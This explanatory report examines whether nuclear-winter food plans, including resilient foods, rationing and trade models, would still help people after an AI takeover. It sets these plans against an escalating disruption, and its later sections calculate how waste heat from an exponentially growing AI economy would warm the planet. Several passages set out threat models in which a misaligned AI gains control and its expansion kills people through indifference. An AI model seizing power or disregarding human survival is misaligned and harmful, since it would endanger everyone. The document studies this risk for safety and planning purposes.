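# One-off shocks and continuing disruption: do resilient-food plans carry over to AI scenarios?

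## What is catastrophe food planning, and why has it entered arguments about AI?

Catastrophe food planning is the study of how people could eat if ordinary farming failed worldwide. Its standard case is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sun for years, causing harvests to collapse. The field is small and dates from the early 2010s.

This kind of modelling also appears in arguments about AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (systems with goals that nobody meant to give them) gain effectively all power over the world. The argument is that if people could survive a nuclear winter, some could also survive a takeover. Whether they could depends a good deal on what the food plans assume.

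The field started in 2011, when the engineer David Denkenberger read a paper suggesting that fungi would take over after the worst disasters and wondered whether people could survive by eating them. According to *Our History*, published by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), that question led him and Joshua Pearce to write a book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014). After it came out, Ray Taylor, who had been a disaster-response medic in Madagascar, contacted Denkenberger, and the two men founded ALLFED in 2017. ALLFED works on any event that could remove 5% or more of the world's calories.

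Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) made the founding calculation in *Feeding everyone*. They compared the calorie needs of all humans for five years with the food that people could make from existing vegetation and fossil fuels, and estimated how quickly each kind of production could grow. They concluded that careful planning and global cooperation could keep humanity alive. The five-year period matters because trees and gas fields are largely stocks, which would run out after some years of use. In *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) expected scaling up this production to deplete natural resources extensively and recommended it only in desperate circumstances.

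### The two standard scenarios and the foods

An abrupt sunlight reduction scenario begins when a nuclear war, large eruption or asteroid impact puts particles into the upper atmosphere, where they can stay for years. Sunlight, temperature and rainfall drop, and in the most severe nuclear winters that researchers have modelled, staple crops fall by up to about 90% in the worst year. In a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, sunlight is unchanged but electricity and industry fail worldwide. The cause might be electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, or a pandemic so severe that people stop going to work. Farmers then have no synthetic fertiliser, pesticides, powered irrigation or machinery. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews both scenarios and gives estimated yield losses for the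 second: 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for maize. A full-scale nuclear war could cause both at once, a combination that *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues) examined early in the field's history.

AI appears in the 2025 review as a possible trigger of catastrophe. It might help someone mount large cyberattacks or develop new biological weapons, or it might raise the risk of nuclear war. None of these scenarios includes a rival economy that keeps growing afterwards.

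The world stores enough food for roughly six months. The quickest way to stretch that is to eat the crops that now go to livestock and biofuel, which would raise the calories available to people by about 70% in normal times. After that come the resilient foods, meaning sources that people can scale up quickly when ordinary farming fails. To qualify, as García Martínez and colleagues define the term, a food must be able to feed a significant part of the world's population, keep up production while resources are short, and reach volume before the stores run out. The main candidates, with estimates from the same review, are these:

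| Food | How it works | Estimated potential |
|---|---|---|
| Relocated crops | Farmers plant cold-tolerant crops, such as potatoes and rapeseed, in and around the tropics | Food for hundreds of millions of people, even in a severe nuclear winter |
| Simple greenhouses | Plastic sheeting on a wooden frame traps the sun's heat | About 30% of world food needs after the first year |
| Seaweed | Seaweed grows on ropes hung from buoys in coastal water | The equivalent of 45% of world calorie demand in under a year |
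| Leaf protein concentrate | Workers press leaves, heat the juice until the protein separates, and dry it | Food for roughly 4 to 18 million people from crop residues in Nigeria alone |
| Sugar from wood | Converted paper mills break plant fibre down into sugar | Everyone's calories, if all harvested wood and crop residues went into it |
| Single-cell protein | Edible microbes grow in tanks on natural gas, hydrogen or another feedstock | Nearly three times everyone's calories, if all natural gas went into it |
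| Mushrooms | Fungi grow in the dark on dead wood | Present production covers about 0.2% of calorie needs |

The figures in the last column can't be added together to get a realistic total. Those for wood and gas are ceilings that assume the world gives up every other use of wood and gas. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could not eat it in those quantities without treating it first. Mushrooms, which started this line of research, turned out to require too much energy and money per calorie, and would now probably serve as a source of vitamin D and other nutrients.

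The foods also differ in what they need from the outside world, and Jehn (2024) sorts them on this basis in *Resilient foods*. Single-cell protein suits a world with a dim sun and a working power grid. He assigns simple greenhouses to a world with normal sun and no grid, although they could also be useful under a dimmed sun, according to the 2025 review. Seaweed suits both cases, since it grows in weak light and needs little more than rope, buoys and boats. In either scenario, most of the replacement food depends on whichever of sunlight or the grid the disaster left intact. When both are disrupted, the remaining options are low-technology foods that tolerate poor light.

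### Three shapes of disruption

A food plan also has to suit the way a disaster unfolds over time. Stream ecologists already had terms for this. Lake (2000), in *Disturbance, patchiness, and diversity in streams*, wrote that a disturbance may be a pulse, a press or a ramp, extending a 1984 theory by Bender, Case and Gilpin that dealt with pulses and presses. A later review, *The evolving legacy of disturbance in stream ecology* (2010), illustrates the terms with a flood (pulse), sediment that pours in from a landslide and keeps coming at a steady level (press), and a long drought (ramp).

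A pulse is a one-off shock that has a single cause, peaks and then fades. For example, a burst pipe floods the kitchen, someone shuts the valve, and the floor dries. A press is a permanent loss that gets no worse, as when a village loses its only bus route. A ramp is an escalating disruption, which grows because its cause keeps growing. For example, a rent that rises 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years.

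To write the difference in symbols, let D₀ be the size of the disruption at the start (for a one-off shock, at its peak) and t the time since then.

- One-off shock: D(t) = D₀ · e^(−t/τ), where τ is the e-folding time, in which a decaying quantity falls to about 37% of its starting value.
- Permanent loss: D(t) = D₀.
- Escalating disruption: D(t) = D₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time.

Suppose τ and T are both four years. After twelve years, the one-off shock has fallen to 5% of its peak, the permanent loss is unchanged, and the escalating disruption has grown to eight times its original size. All three began at the same level, so a plan's success in the first year of one is little evidence that it would work in the twelfth year of another.

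Sunlight reduction is a one-off shock, because the particles eventually fall out of the air. Infrastructure loss is harder to classify, because it ends only if people repair the grid. Jehn expects both scenarios to last for several years, which implies that they would. Neither scenario escalates. The field set itself apart from research on problems that keep getting worse. Baum and colleagues observed that food-security research usually deals with gradual trends such as population growth and environmental degradation, and they studied sudden collapses instead. A disruption that is fast and also doesn't end fits neither body of research.

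Lake insisted on separating a disturbance from the response to it, since either can take any of the three shapes. For example, sunlight can return to normal after dimming while society does not recover. García Martínez and colleagues leave open whether some shocks are so large that social order breaks down regardless of preparation.

### The argument that people are hard to kill

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about threats to humanity, including AI. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Many participants thought AI would struggle to reduce the population that far. One team pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara. Another argued that an AI at war with some humans would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than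 to exterminate raccoons. Tracking everyone down would take enormous resources, and people who posed no threat would not be worth the effort.

This is a good argument when the threat is deliberate killing. An attack that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, which is 160 times the tournament's threshold. Resilient foods appear to strengthen the argument, because the survivors would then include the desert and island populations and a much larger group of people who had lost their harvests but kept some factories and boats.

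The argument has to be judged on its content, because the forecasters' track record doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. They badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the same follow-up found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

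AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, responds to it directly in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* It concedes that many people would probably survive a nuclear war and that an AI might well ignore people in remote places. But it argues that an AI in uncontested control could then expand its industry exponentially, in effect as a technological civilisation of its own. Such a civilisation "isn't confined to a blast radius" as a bomb is, or limited by antibodies as a pandemic is. Its growth would eventually be limited by the matter and energy in the solar system.

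If that is right, remoteness protects people from attack but not from warming air or diverted sunlight. Desert herders and islanders may even be more vulnerable to these changes than city dwellers, since they live directly off the local climate and have no industrial food to fall back on.

### How an AI could do harm without wanting to

The worry about an indifferent AI is that its industrial expansion could kill people without any hostility towards them, much as building a reservoir drowns the field mice in the valley. Industrial expansion here means rapid growth of the factories, power plants and computers that AI systems build and run. These take up land and use energy, which ends up as waste heat in the surroundings. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes an Earth covered by infrastructure and scorched by waste heat and, further out, an AI that captures all the sun's energy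 or takes the planets apart for raw materials.

It does require that the AI not bother to spare people, even though doing so might take few of its resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources available to such an AI. An AI that cared about people even slightly might give up that much. The same essay makes an important exception for an AI in a hurry. If a month's delay would lose it more than one part in a million of what it valued, a very small concern for humans would no longer be enough.

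Another essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, suggests that an AI in a hurry might burn living matter for energy. Burning the living matter on a square metre would yield about ten times the energy that sunlight supplies to that area in a day. The essay gives this figure from memory, but even if it is right, only an extremely impatient AI would destroy the biosphere to gain ten days of sunshine. The heat and land use of an economy that keeps doubling are a more serious concern, because they don't depend on the AI wanting anything that living things contain.

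AISafety.info lists several exceptions. People might never build a superintelligence, or might align it, control it or stop it partway, and an AI that took over might still care about humans a little, perhaps because of a deal. The page gives no timetable. It says the doubling times would be much shorter than people are used to, but doesn't give a number. The difference between ten years and two hundred matters a great deal to anyone trying to grow food in the meantime.

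### What the comparison with nuclear winter depends on

The damage from a nuclear winter eventually stops without anyone intervening. An AI's industrial expansion stops when it reaches a physical limit, when the AI chooses to stop, or when someone forces it to. Conditions might then hold steady, leaving people with a permanent loss at whatever level the disruption had reached.

**Does the disruption grow faster than people can respond?** Adaptation lag is the gap between present conditions and the conditions that people's crops, equipment and habits are suited to. For example, a farmer may have seed suited to the temperatures of ten years ago. Tolerance is the largest adaptation lag at which people can still produce enough food. People can survive endless change as long as the lag stays below their tolerance. Once the lag exceeds it, a food source that still needs five years of preparation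 is no help.

**Do people still control the means of responding?** In the founding calculation, Denkenberger and Pearce assumed that they would, with no massive destruction of infrastructure and no breakdown of cooperation or trade. The trade assumption alone matters a lot, since in one model of a severe nuclear winter, ending international food trade leaves 32–85% of people in famine even with various resilient foods in production. After an AI takeover, the AI would by definition control the gas wells, power stations, ports and paper mills. Unlike soot in the stratosphere, it would have its own uses for them and could compete with protein factories for natural gas.

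## How much do nuclear-winter food plans rely on the sunlight coming back?

Most food plans for reduced sunlight start from the same hypothetical war, in which the United States and Russia detonate about 4,400 nuclear weapons over cities in May and the fires send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated the climate effects of this war with a modern climate model and compared the results with those from an older model from 2007. At the time, these were the only two simulations of the scenario with comprehensive climate models, and the climate scientist Alan Robock worked on both.

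Other researchers use the simulated weather to estimate crop yields, then use those yields to estimate how many people could eat. The food plans therefore include the recovery in sunlight from the first step, but that doesn't show how much they depend on it.

### How the soot clears

Rain washes ordinary smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot from burning cities would stay up for years because it is dark. Sunlight heats the particles, and the warmed air rises and carries them up. In the newer model, the soot reaches about 80 km, far above any rain. It starts drifting into the Southern Hemisphere within two weeks.

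For the first six months, only 30–40% of normal sunlight reaches the ground. In the newer model, sunlight stays below 40% of normal for three years. One year after the war, the world is 9.5°C colder on average, and the interiors of North America and Eurasia are at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers. In Iowa, the daily minimum temperature rises above freezing only once in two years.

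Conditions then improve, but not all at once. Sunlight returns to normal after about ten years. The average temperature is still 6°C below normal in year six but rises quickly after that. Rainfall is lowest around the end of the third year, at 58% below normal, and recovers one to two years after temperature does. The Asian summer monsoon is absent for at least seven years. A farmer in India might therefore have tolerable temperatures for a year or two before dependable rain returns.

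The e-folding time of the soot is 3.5 years in the newer model and 4.6 years in the older one. If the soot cleared at a constant rate, the amount M left after t years, in millions of tonnes, would be

M(t) = 150 · e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the e-folding time. The simulations can be compared with this formula at year ten:

| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| E-folding time | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
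| Soot left after ten years, by the formula | 9 million tonnes | 17 million tonnes |
| Soot left after ten years, in the simulation | Under 2 million tonnes | 19 million tonnes |

The older model stays close to the formula because its particles never change size. In the newer model, particles collide and stick together, growing to more than ten times their radius in the older model. After about two years they are heavy enough to fall much faster. Because the clearing speeds up, a single e-folding time describes the early years better than the late ones. A drop from 150 million tonnes to 2 million in ten years requires an average e-folding time of about 2.3 years.

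The particles in the newer model clear faster than those in the older one, but they block more light while they are aloft, and the world is 1–2°C colder in years two to five, when the disaster is at its worst.

Soot from a smaller war might stay in the atmosphere longer. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills and colleagues (2014) gave an e-folding time of 8.7 years for the 5 million tonnes of soot that a war between India and Pakistan could produce. That figure is probably too high because they held the particle size fixed. But the older model also gives a longer time for the small war, at six years compared with 4.6 for the large one.

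### What does not come back

The newer simulation runs for twenty years and ends colder than it began. Average temperatures stay 0.5–1°C below normal for up to fifteen years after the war, because the oceans have lost so much heat and sea ice has spread. Coupe and colleagues describe the final climate as a new, colder state with "no sign of further warming". In this report's terms, a nuclear winter is a one-off shock plus a small permanent loss. The remaining cooling is roughly 5–10% of the cooling after the first year.

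The sea recovers far more slowly than the air. Cheryl Harrison's team estimated in *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (2022) that after the same war the ocean would need decades to recover at the surface and hundreds of years at depth. Changes to Arctic sea ice would probably last for thousands of years. Gruber (2022), the journal editor who handled the paper, highlighted its finding that the growth of the microscopic plants at the base of the marine food web would fall by more than half worldwide and still be below its pre-war level many decades later.

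These lingering effects are less certain than those of the first ten years. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) notes that predictions for the ocean come from a single Earth system model. But it accepts that the oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone, and that new ice could prolong the cold by reflecting sunlight.

The lasting damage would be mostly to the oceans, and marine fish provide less than 1% as many calories as crops do. Fishing communities would suffer for generations, but the world's total food supply would hardly change. The land would get most of its sunlight and warmth back within a decade.

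### The dispute over how much soot there would be

Some scientists doubt that so much soot would rise so high. The dispute has centred on a war between India and Pakistan in which each side uses fifty weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the two main research groups differ over the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a nuclear explosion in a crowded city. Mills and colleagues expected global cooling, but Reisner and colleagues, who modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the climate response in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), concluded that widespread cooling was unlikely. Reisner works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. When the magazine Eos asked him about the larger war that Coupe and colleagues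 had simulated, he called the effect on climate unresolved.

The National Academies' committee reviewed the evidence but ran no models. It found that the fires and their emissions were among the most uncertain steps in the causal chain. Past city fires may be a poor guide because modern cities have different materials and fire protection. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The committee also objected to the simple assumptions about smoke height in many earlier studies. It thought a war would more plausibly use about half of an arsenal than all of it. The largest war it proposed for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number assumed in the 150-million-tonne scenario.

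Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet substantially, but they disagree about how much would get there, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). University and civilian researchers are largely on one side, and scientists from the weapons laboratories on the other. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their judgment. That is a reason to replicate their work, but it doesn't show that their fire models are wrong. A United Nations panel plans to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

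The dispute between Reisner and Mills matters a lot for how much food people would need, but much less for whether the plans carry over to a disruption that never ends. They disagree about the height of the peak, and neither expects the soot to stay in the atmosphere. If Reisner is right, the shock would be milder than the one the food plans were designed for, but it would still be a one-off.

### From a darker sky to an empty plate

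In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues made the standard estimate of the famine. They simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat country by country, as well as the world's fish catch and the grass that feeds livestock. They estimated that 150 million tonnes of soot would cut crop production by 89% and that 75% of people would starve.

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, took those crop losses and calculated what people could do about them. Most of the team works for ALLFED. Their model covers the ten years after the war month by month. For each month it adds up crops, meat, milk, fish and any resilient foods, and subtracts waste, animal feed and biofuel. They then use linear optimisation (a standard method for finding the best plan when all the limits are simple sums) to schedule when people eat the stored food,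 so that the worst month is as good as possible. Further rounds smooth out the diet and raise total production without making that month worse.

The model's result is the percentage of calorie needs met. A result of 68% means that 68% of people get 2,100 kilocalories a day and everyone else gets nothing. For the scenario with trade, Rivers and colleagues ran the model once for the whole world. For the scenario without trade, they ran it separately for each country, capped each country's result at 100%, and took the population-weighted average.

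They added the possible responses one at a time:

- **Simple adaptations:** countries stop making biofuel from food crops after six months and stop feeding edible crops to animals after twelve. Food prices triple, and waste after harvest falls from 24–29% of production to 6–10%.
- **Rationing:** people can save stored food and meat for any of the 120 months. Without rationing, they eat the stores within the first twelve.
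- **Humans prioritised:** animals and biofuel plants get no edible crops in any month when this would leave people short, with an exception for dairy animals. Farmers stop breeding other livestock.
- **Resilient foods:** people relocate crops and build greenhouses, seaweed farms, sugar plants and single-cell protein factories.

| Responses in place | Needs met without trade | Needs met with trade |
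|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Simple adaptations | 29% | 52% |
| Simple adaptations and rationing | 37% | – |
| The same, with humans prioritised | 51% | 69% |
| The same, with resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

These figures come from the manuscript. Rivers and colleagues' published abstract in *Global Food Security* has the same conclusions, and García Martínez and colleagues cite the published paper for the same rise from 15% to 51%.

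The 15% figure is weak as a forecast because the model assumes that people are guaranteed only a tenth of their minimum needs before animals and biofuel plants take their usual share, so cattle keep eating maize during a famine. Most of the improvement without trade, from 15% to 51%, comes from using existing food better, before anyone builds greenhouses. Losing trade also does harm by itself, since even with 2020's harvests and all three of the first responses, a world without food trade would meet only 94% of needs.

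Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it. The difference makes sense because, without trade, a country with a long coast could grow more seaweed than its people could eat while people in inland countries went hungry. Factories provide most of the extra food in cold countries, where the ground freezes, while relocated crops, greenhouses and seaweed provide most of it in the tropics.

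### Where the recovery enters the food model

A simplified version of the optimisation shows how the recovery matters. Suppose there is only one kind of food and it never spoils. Let s₀ be the food in store at the start, measured in months of normal need, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the production in each month as a share of need. By any month T, people can't have eaten more than the original store plus everything produced so far. The best steady ration z is therefore

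z = the smallest value, over every T from 1 to 120, of (s₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

The ration depends on the worst stretch of time. If production recovers, that stretch ends, and people can divide the stores over a known number of months. Without a recovery, it lasts the whole 120 months of the calculation, and extending the calculation makes it longer.

The ten-year limit is a mild assumption for a nuclear winter but a strong one for any other scenario. Rivers and colleagues chose it because it covers the years of lowest crop production. The sunlight has returned by then, so if there is no second war, it is sensible for a plan to use up all its stored food by month 120.

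Rivers and colleagues estimate that the food stored in May would cover everyone's minimum needs for 12 months, before waste. That is twice the six months that García Martínez and colleagues quote from earlier work. The 12-month figure includes the buffer that countries normally keep in case the next harvest fails. If they leave that buffer alone, simple adaptations and rationing together reach only 28% without trade, instead of 37%.

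In the best case, which has trade and resilient foods, food supply is at its lowest over the first 53 months. Twelve months of stored food spread evenly over that period meets about 23% of needs. Subtracting that from the total of 109% leaves about 86% from new production. The subtraction is crude, because some resilient foods take time to reach full volume and production in the 53rd month would not equal the average. But it suggests that the best case would still meet most food needs if the sunlight didn't return, since most of its food is newly produced.

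Without trade, the plan depends more on stored food. Resilient foods add 17 points when people ration the stores but only 11 when they don't, probably because factories take years to reach full output. If people eat the stored grain in the first year, the worst month can arrive before the factories are ready. The problem is worse in Nigeria, which harvests late in the year and has little food in store. People there would run short within the first six months, and resilient foods that arrived after that would be of limited use to them.

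The plan is weaker than it could be because it assumes recovery. Rivers and colleagues assume that construction of single-cell protein factories stops after month 33, although more building would be technically feasible. A factory that opens late in a nuclear winter has too few years to earn back its high cost before ordinary food returns. If the loss were permanent, people would no longer have that reason to stop building, provided they still had steel, engineers and natural gas.

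### Why relocated crops can't replace a harvest of zero

The relocated crops in the model are potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and sugar beet, and their effect on the harvest comes from a short formula. If f is the fraction of the normal harvest that would survive the bad weather, then relocation raises it to

f^0.80

The gain from relocation begins ten months after the war. In the coldest year, about 11% of the normal harvest would survive, and relocation would raise this to about 17%. Where half the harvest survives, relocation raises it to 57%. The formula raises the surviving share to a power, so it gives zero where nothing survives. Rivers and colleagues chose it partly to avoid predicting harvests where nothing can grow.

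The formula also limits the gain from relocation, f^0.80 − f, to at most 8% of a normal harvest, which it reaches when about a third of the normal harvest survives. As conditions worsen from there, relocation multiplies the surviving harvest by a larger number but adds less food. If only 1% of the normal harvest survives, relocation multiplies it by two and a half, to 2.5% of normal.

Greenhouses have the same limit in this model, because the model sets their yield at 1.44 times that of outdoor crops, after the gain from relocation. This is probably too pessimistic, since a real greenhouse might grow something where outdoor crops had failed completely.

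The team chose the exponent to match the global average from a crop model run for the worst year of the nuclear winter, then applied it to every country and every year. They also assumed plenty of nitrogen fertiliser in the crop run, 100 kg per hectare on all cropland, reasoning that present-day factories would keep running while less land could grow anything. This is a reasonable shortcut for a disaster that stays within the range of a nuclear winter, but it gives little information about harvests in a climate that moves beyond that range and keeps changing.

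If all outdoor farming stopped for good, seaweed and the two factory foods would be the only resilient foods in the model still in production. Rivers and colleagues limit seaweed to 10% of people's calories because of its iodine and because it is hard to digest in bulk. Most of the remaining calories would have to come from factories.

### What the model leaves out

Rivers and colleagues model food and almost nothing else. They leave out deaths from the explosions, damage to power grids and transport, further fighting, food riots, mass migration, hoarding and economic collapse. They also leave out the loss of trade in seeds, fertiliser and pesticides, the loss of solar and wind power, and frozen water and sewer pipes. They therefore call their percentages a probable upper limit on how many people would survive the famine, especially without trade.

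The model also leaves out some problems on farms. Hot soot would destroy ozone and expose crops to stronger ultraviolet light, and there is little research on how much this would lower yields in a nuclear winter. Many farmers would also be planting crops they had never grown. The model doesn't track fat or protein, although other work suggests that a mixture of resilient foods could provide an adequate diet. It also doesn't track how food is distributed within a country, so it treats a rich city and a poor village the same.

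The building programme is also very ambitious. Each day, farmers would have to add about 2,100 square kilometres of seaweed farms, using around 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope. In 2016 the world made less than 230 tonnes a day. Rivers and colleagues think existing plastics production could supply the raw material, so the difficulty would be twisting it into rope. They also expect governments or companies to have spent $30–300 million on research and pilot plants beforehand.

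Trade is the most important assumption, since it accounts for the difference between 68% and 109%. Countries restricted food exports in 2007–08, in 2020 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, all in response to much smaller shocks. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, used a network model of the food trade and found that a sunlight reduction could cut imports by 50–100% in many countries. Rivers and colleagues suggest, as a reason for hope, that countries with more food to spare are more likely to keep exporting. If so, resilient foods would help preserve trade, and they are most useful when trade continues.

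These omissions have little to do with sunlight. A plan could fail even if sunlight returned on schedule, because trade in fertiliser had stopped. But the expected recovery does make the social assumptions easier to believe, because governments would only have to maintain rationing for several years and could tell people roughly when it would end.

### The same stores against three shapes of disruption

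The following example uses round numbers to isolate the effect of time and does not come from any of the models above. Suppose a disaster leaves the world 60% short of the food it needs, and people start with 12 months of food in store. In the one-off shock, the shortfall shrinks with an e-folding time of 3.5 years. In the permanent loss, it stays at 60%. In the escalating disruption, it grows with a doubling time of 3.5 years until production reaches zero.

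For the one-off shock, the food missing over the whole disaster is the initial shortfall multiplied by the e-folding time:

0.6 × 3.5 years = 2.1 years of food

This is a large but finite amount, and a 12-month store covers nearly half of it. For the other two shapes, the missing food has no upper limit, because it keeps adding up for as long as people need to eat.

| | One-off shock | Permanent loss | Escalating disruption |
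|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall after five years | 14% | 60% | 100% |
| Time until the store runs out, if everyone eats normally | 27 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Food missing over ten years | 2.0 years' worth | 6.0 years' worth | 9.4 years' worth |
| Food missing over twenty years | 2.1 years' worth | 12 years' worth | 19.4 years' worth |
| Best steady ration over ten years | 88% | 50% | 16% |
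| Best steady ration over twenty years | 88% | 45% | 8% |

The store runs out after a similar time in each case, so it would be hard to tell from the first year's depletion which disaster was happening. The rations it can support do differ. After a one-off shock, careful saving can provide 88% of people's needs every month, whether the plan covers ten years or twenty. Under a permanent loss, the same store adds ten percentage points to the ration over ten years but only five over twenty. In the escalating case, farming stops after about two and a half years, and no way of dividing the remaining food feeds many people for long.

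Suppose that people can build a new resilient-food source that supplies 30% of the world's needs, starting exactly one year after the disaster. In the one-off shock, this is enough to feed everyone. People use about seven and a half months' worth of stored food, mostly during the first year, and then the harvests catch up. The same plan runs out of food after 28 months in the permanent loss and after 20 months in the escalating disruption.

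A source twice as large would supply 60% of needs, which is exactly the shortfall in the permanent loss, so people could survive indefinitely. A permanent loss is therefore survivable, but only if people replace all the missing production, since they can't wait for it to return. In the escalating case, even the larger source would only extend survival to 29 months.

These results depend on the size of the food store. With six months of food instead of twelve, even the successful plan for the one-off shock would be short by about six weeks' worth of food. The example is also harsh because it puts the worst shortfall on the first day. In a real nuclear winter, the oceans cool slowly, so the coldest period comes about two years after the war and people would have longer to build.

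The example's treatment of the escalating disruption is optimistic, because the new food source runs undisturbed while farming disappears. A source large enough to meet all human food needs would solve the problem only if whatever was destroying the farms did not also disrupt the factories.

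## What would a growing AI economy do to growing conditions, and how quickly?

The harm to farming from an industrial expansion would depend mostly on its power source. Nuclear plants add heat to the planet, and fossil fuels add heat and carbon dioxide. Solar panels take up land, and collectors in space could eventually block sunlight. All of these effects would worsen as the economy grew. Some would end when the machines stopped, but others would last for centuries.

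### Waste heat

Waste heat from machines powered by uranium or coal adds to the heat the sun supplies, so the Earth warms until it radiates the extra heat into space.

The waste heat from the world's energy use is at present tiny compared with the warming from greenhouse gases. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is about 2 × 10^13 W, or 0.04 W per square metre of the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure and compares it with the 2.7 W per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, which is nearly seventy times as much.

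If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach 4 W per square metre, about the same as the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A thousandfold rise would bring it to 40 W. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that the output of a fully automated economy would double about once a year. If energy use grew at that rate, it would reach a hundred times today's level in 6.6 years and a thousand times in 10, so a serious climate problem would become ten times as large in 3.3 years.

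Balbi and Lingam give a formula for the warming. With the Earth's present values, it is

ΔT = 288 · [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin, and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs, also in watts per square metre. The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

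The paper uses three levels of warming from earlier research that might make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable. A rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 12°C, heat stress could make large regions unlivable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could become a moist greenhouse, in which so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the oceans gradually escape into space. According to the formula, warming would reach these levels when energy use is about 510, 1,050 and 4,300 times today's. If energy use doubled every year, that would take 9, 10 and 12 years.

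Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They get 67 years if energy use grows at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's power demand. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that people would die out long before then. As a projection of the current trend, 67 years is too short, because the calculation applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use from the first year, and AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if industry moved into space, though the arithmetic is easy to check. If energy use doubled every year, the surface would reach the boiling point in about 14 years.

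### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula gives the temperature that the Earth would eventually reach, and the ocean delays this by taking up heat. A rough calculation shows how much time that buys. Suppose that the top 70 metres of the ocean warm along with the air, and that 4 W per square metre would eventually warm the world by 3°C. This is a typical estimate, and it is higher than the formula's 1.2°C because it includes feedbacks such as extra water vapour and melting ice. Then

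C · dT/dt = Q − λT

where T is the warming so far, C is the heat needed to warm each square metre by 1°C, and λ is the extra heat that the Earth radiates for each degree of warming, here 1.3 W per square metre. If Q doubles every year, T works out at about Q/5.8, whereas it would eventually reach Q/1.3 if Q stopped growing. When energy use reaches a hundred times today's level, the world is therefore only 0.7°C warmer instead of 3°C. At a thousand times, it is 7°C warmer instead of 30°C.

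The ocean delays the warming by only about two years, because two more doublings nearly cancel its protection. Twice the depth of water would add less than another year. Farms would probably get a shorter delay, because land warms faster than the sea and most of the machines would presumably be on land. Waste heat already noticeably warms some large cities.

The 30°C figure isn't reliable either, because estimates of how strongly the climate responds come from much smaller changes. Ordinary climate models don't suit a very hot, wet atmosphere, so Leconte, Forget and colleagues built one that does for *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013). They raised the sunlight in steps from today's average of 341 W per square metre. At about 375 W, the model no longer reached a stable temperature, because the air held so much water vapour that the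 planet couldn't radiate heat as fast as it absorbed it. This runaway greenhouse ends only when the oceans have evaporated.

At today's reflectivity, the Earth would absorb about 24 of those extra 34 W. An economy that used 600 times as much energy as today's would release the same amount as waste heat. Balbi and Lingam's formula, which doesn't include feedbacks, gives only 7°C of warming at that point, so it can badly underestimate the danger. The comparison is rough because Leconte and colleagues were studying a brighter sun, and heat from machines would be distributed differently, but it puts the threshold below a thousandfold rise. Oceans take a very long time to evaporate, so people would face only the early stages of the heating.

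Solar panels add heat because they are dark and absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a speculative essay, overlooks this when it treats solar power as thermally safe because it only redirects heat that was arriving anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel would add 0.3 W of heat for each watt it supplied, if the surface under it had reflected 30% of the light. Real panels waste most of the light they absorb, so they have to cover more ground to supply the same power. Black panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, on cropland that had reflected about a fifth, would add roughly one watt of heat per watt supplied, while a nuclear plant releases about three. Solar power therefore delays the heat problem by a doubling or two but doesn't remove it, and land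 runs short first.

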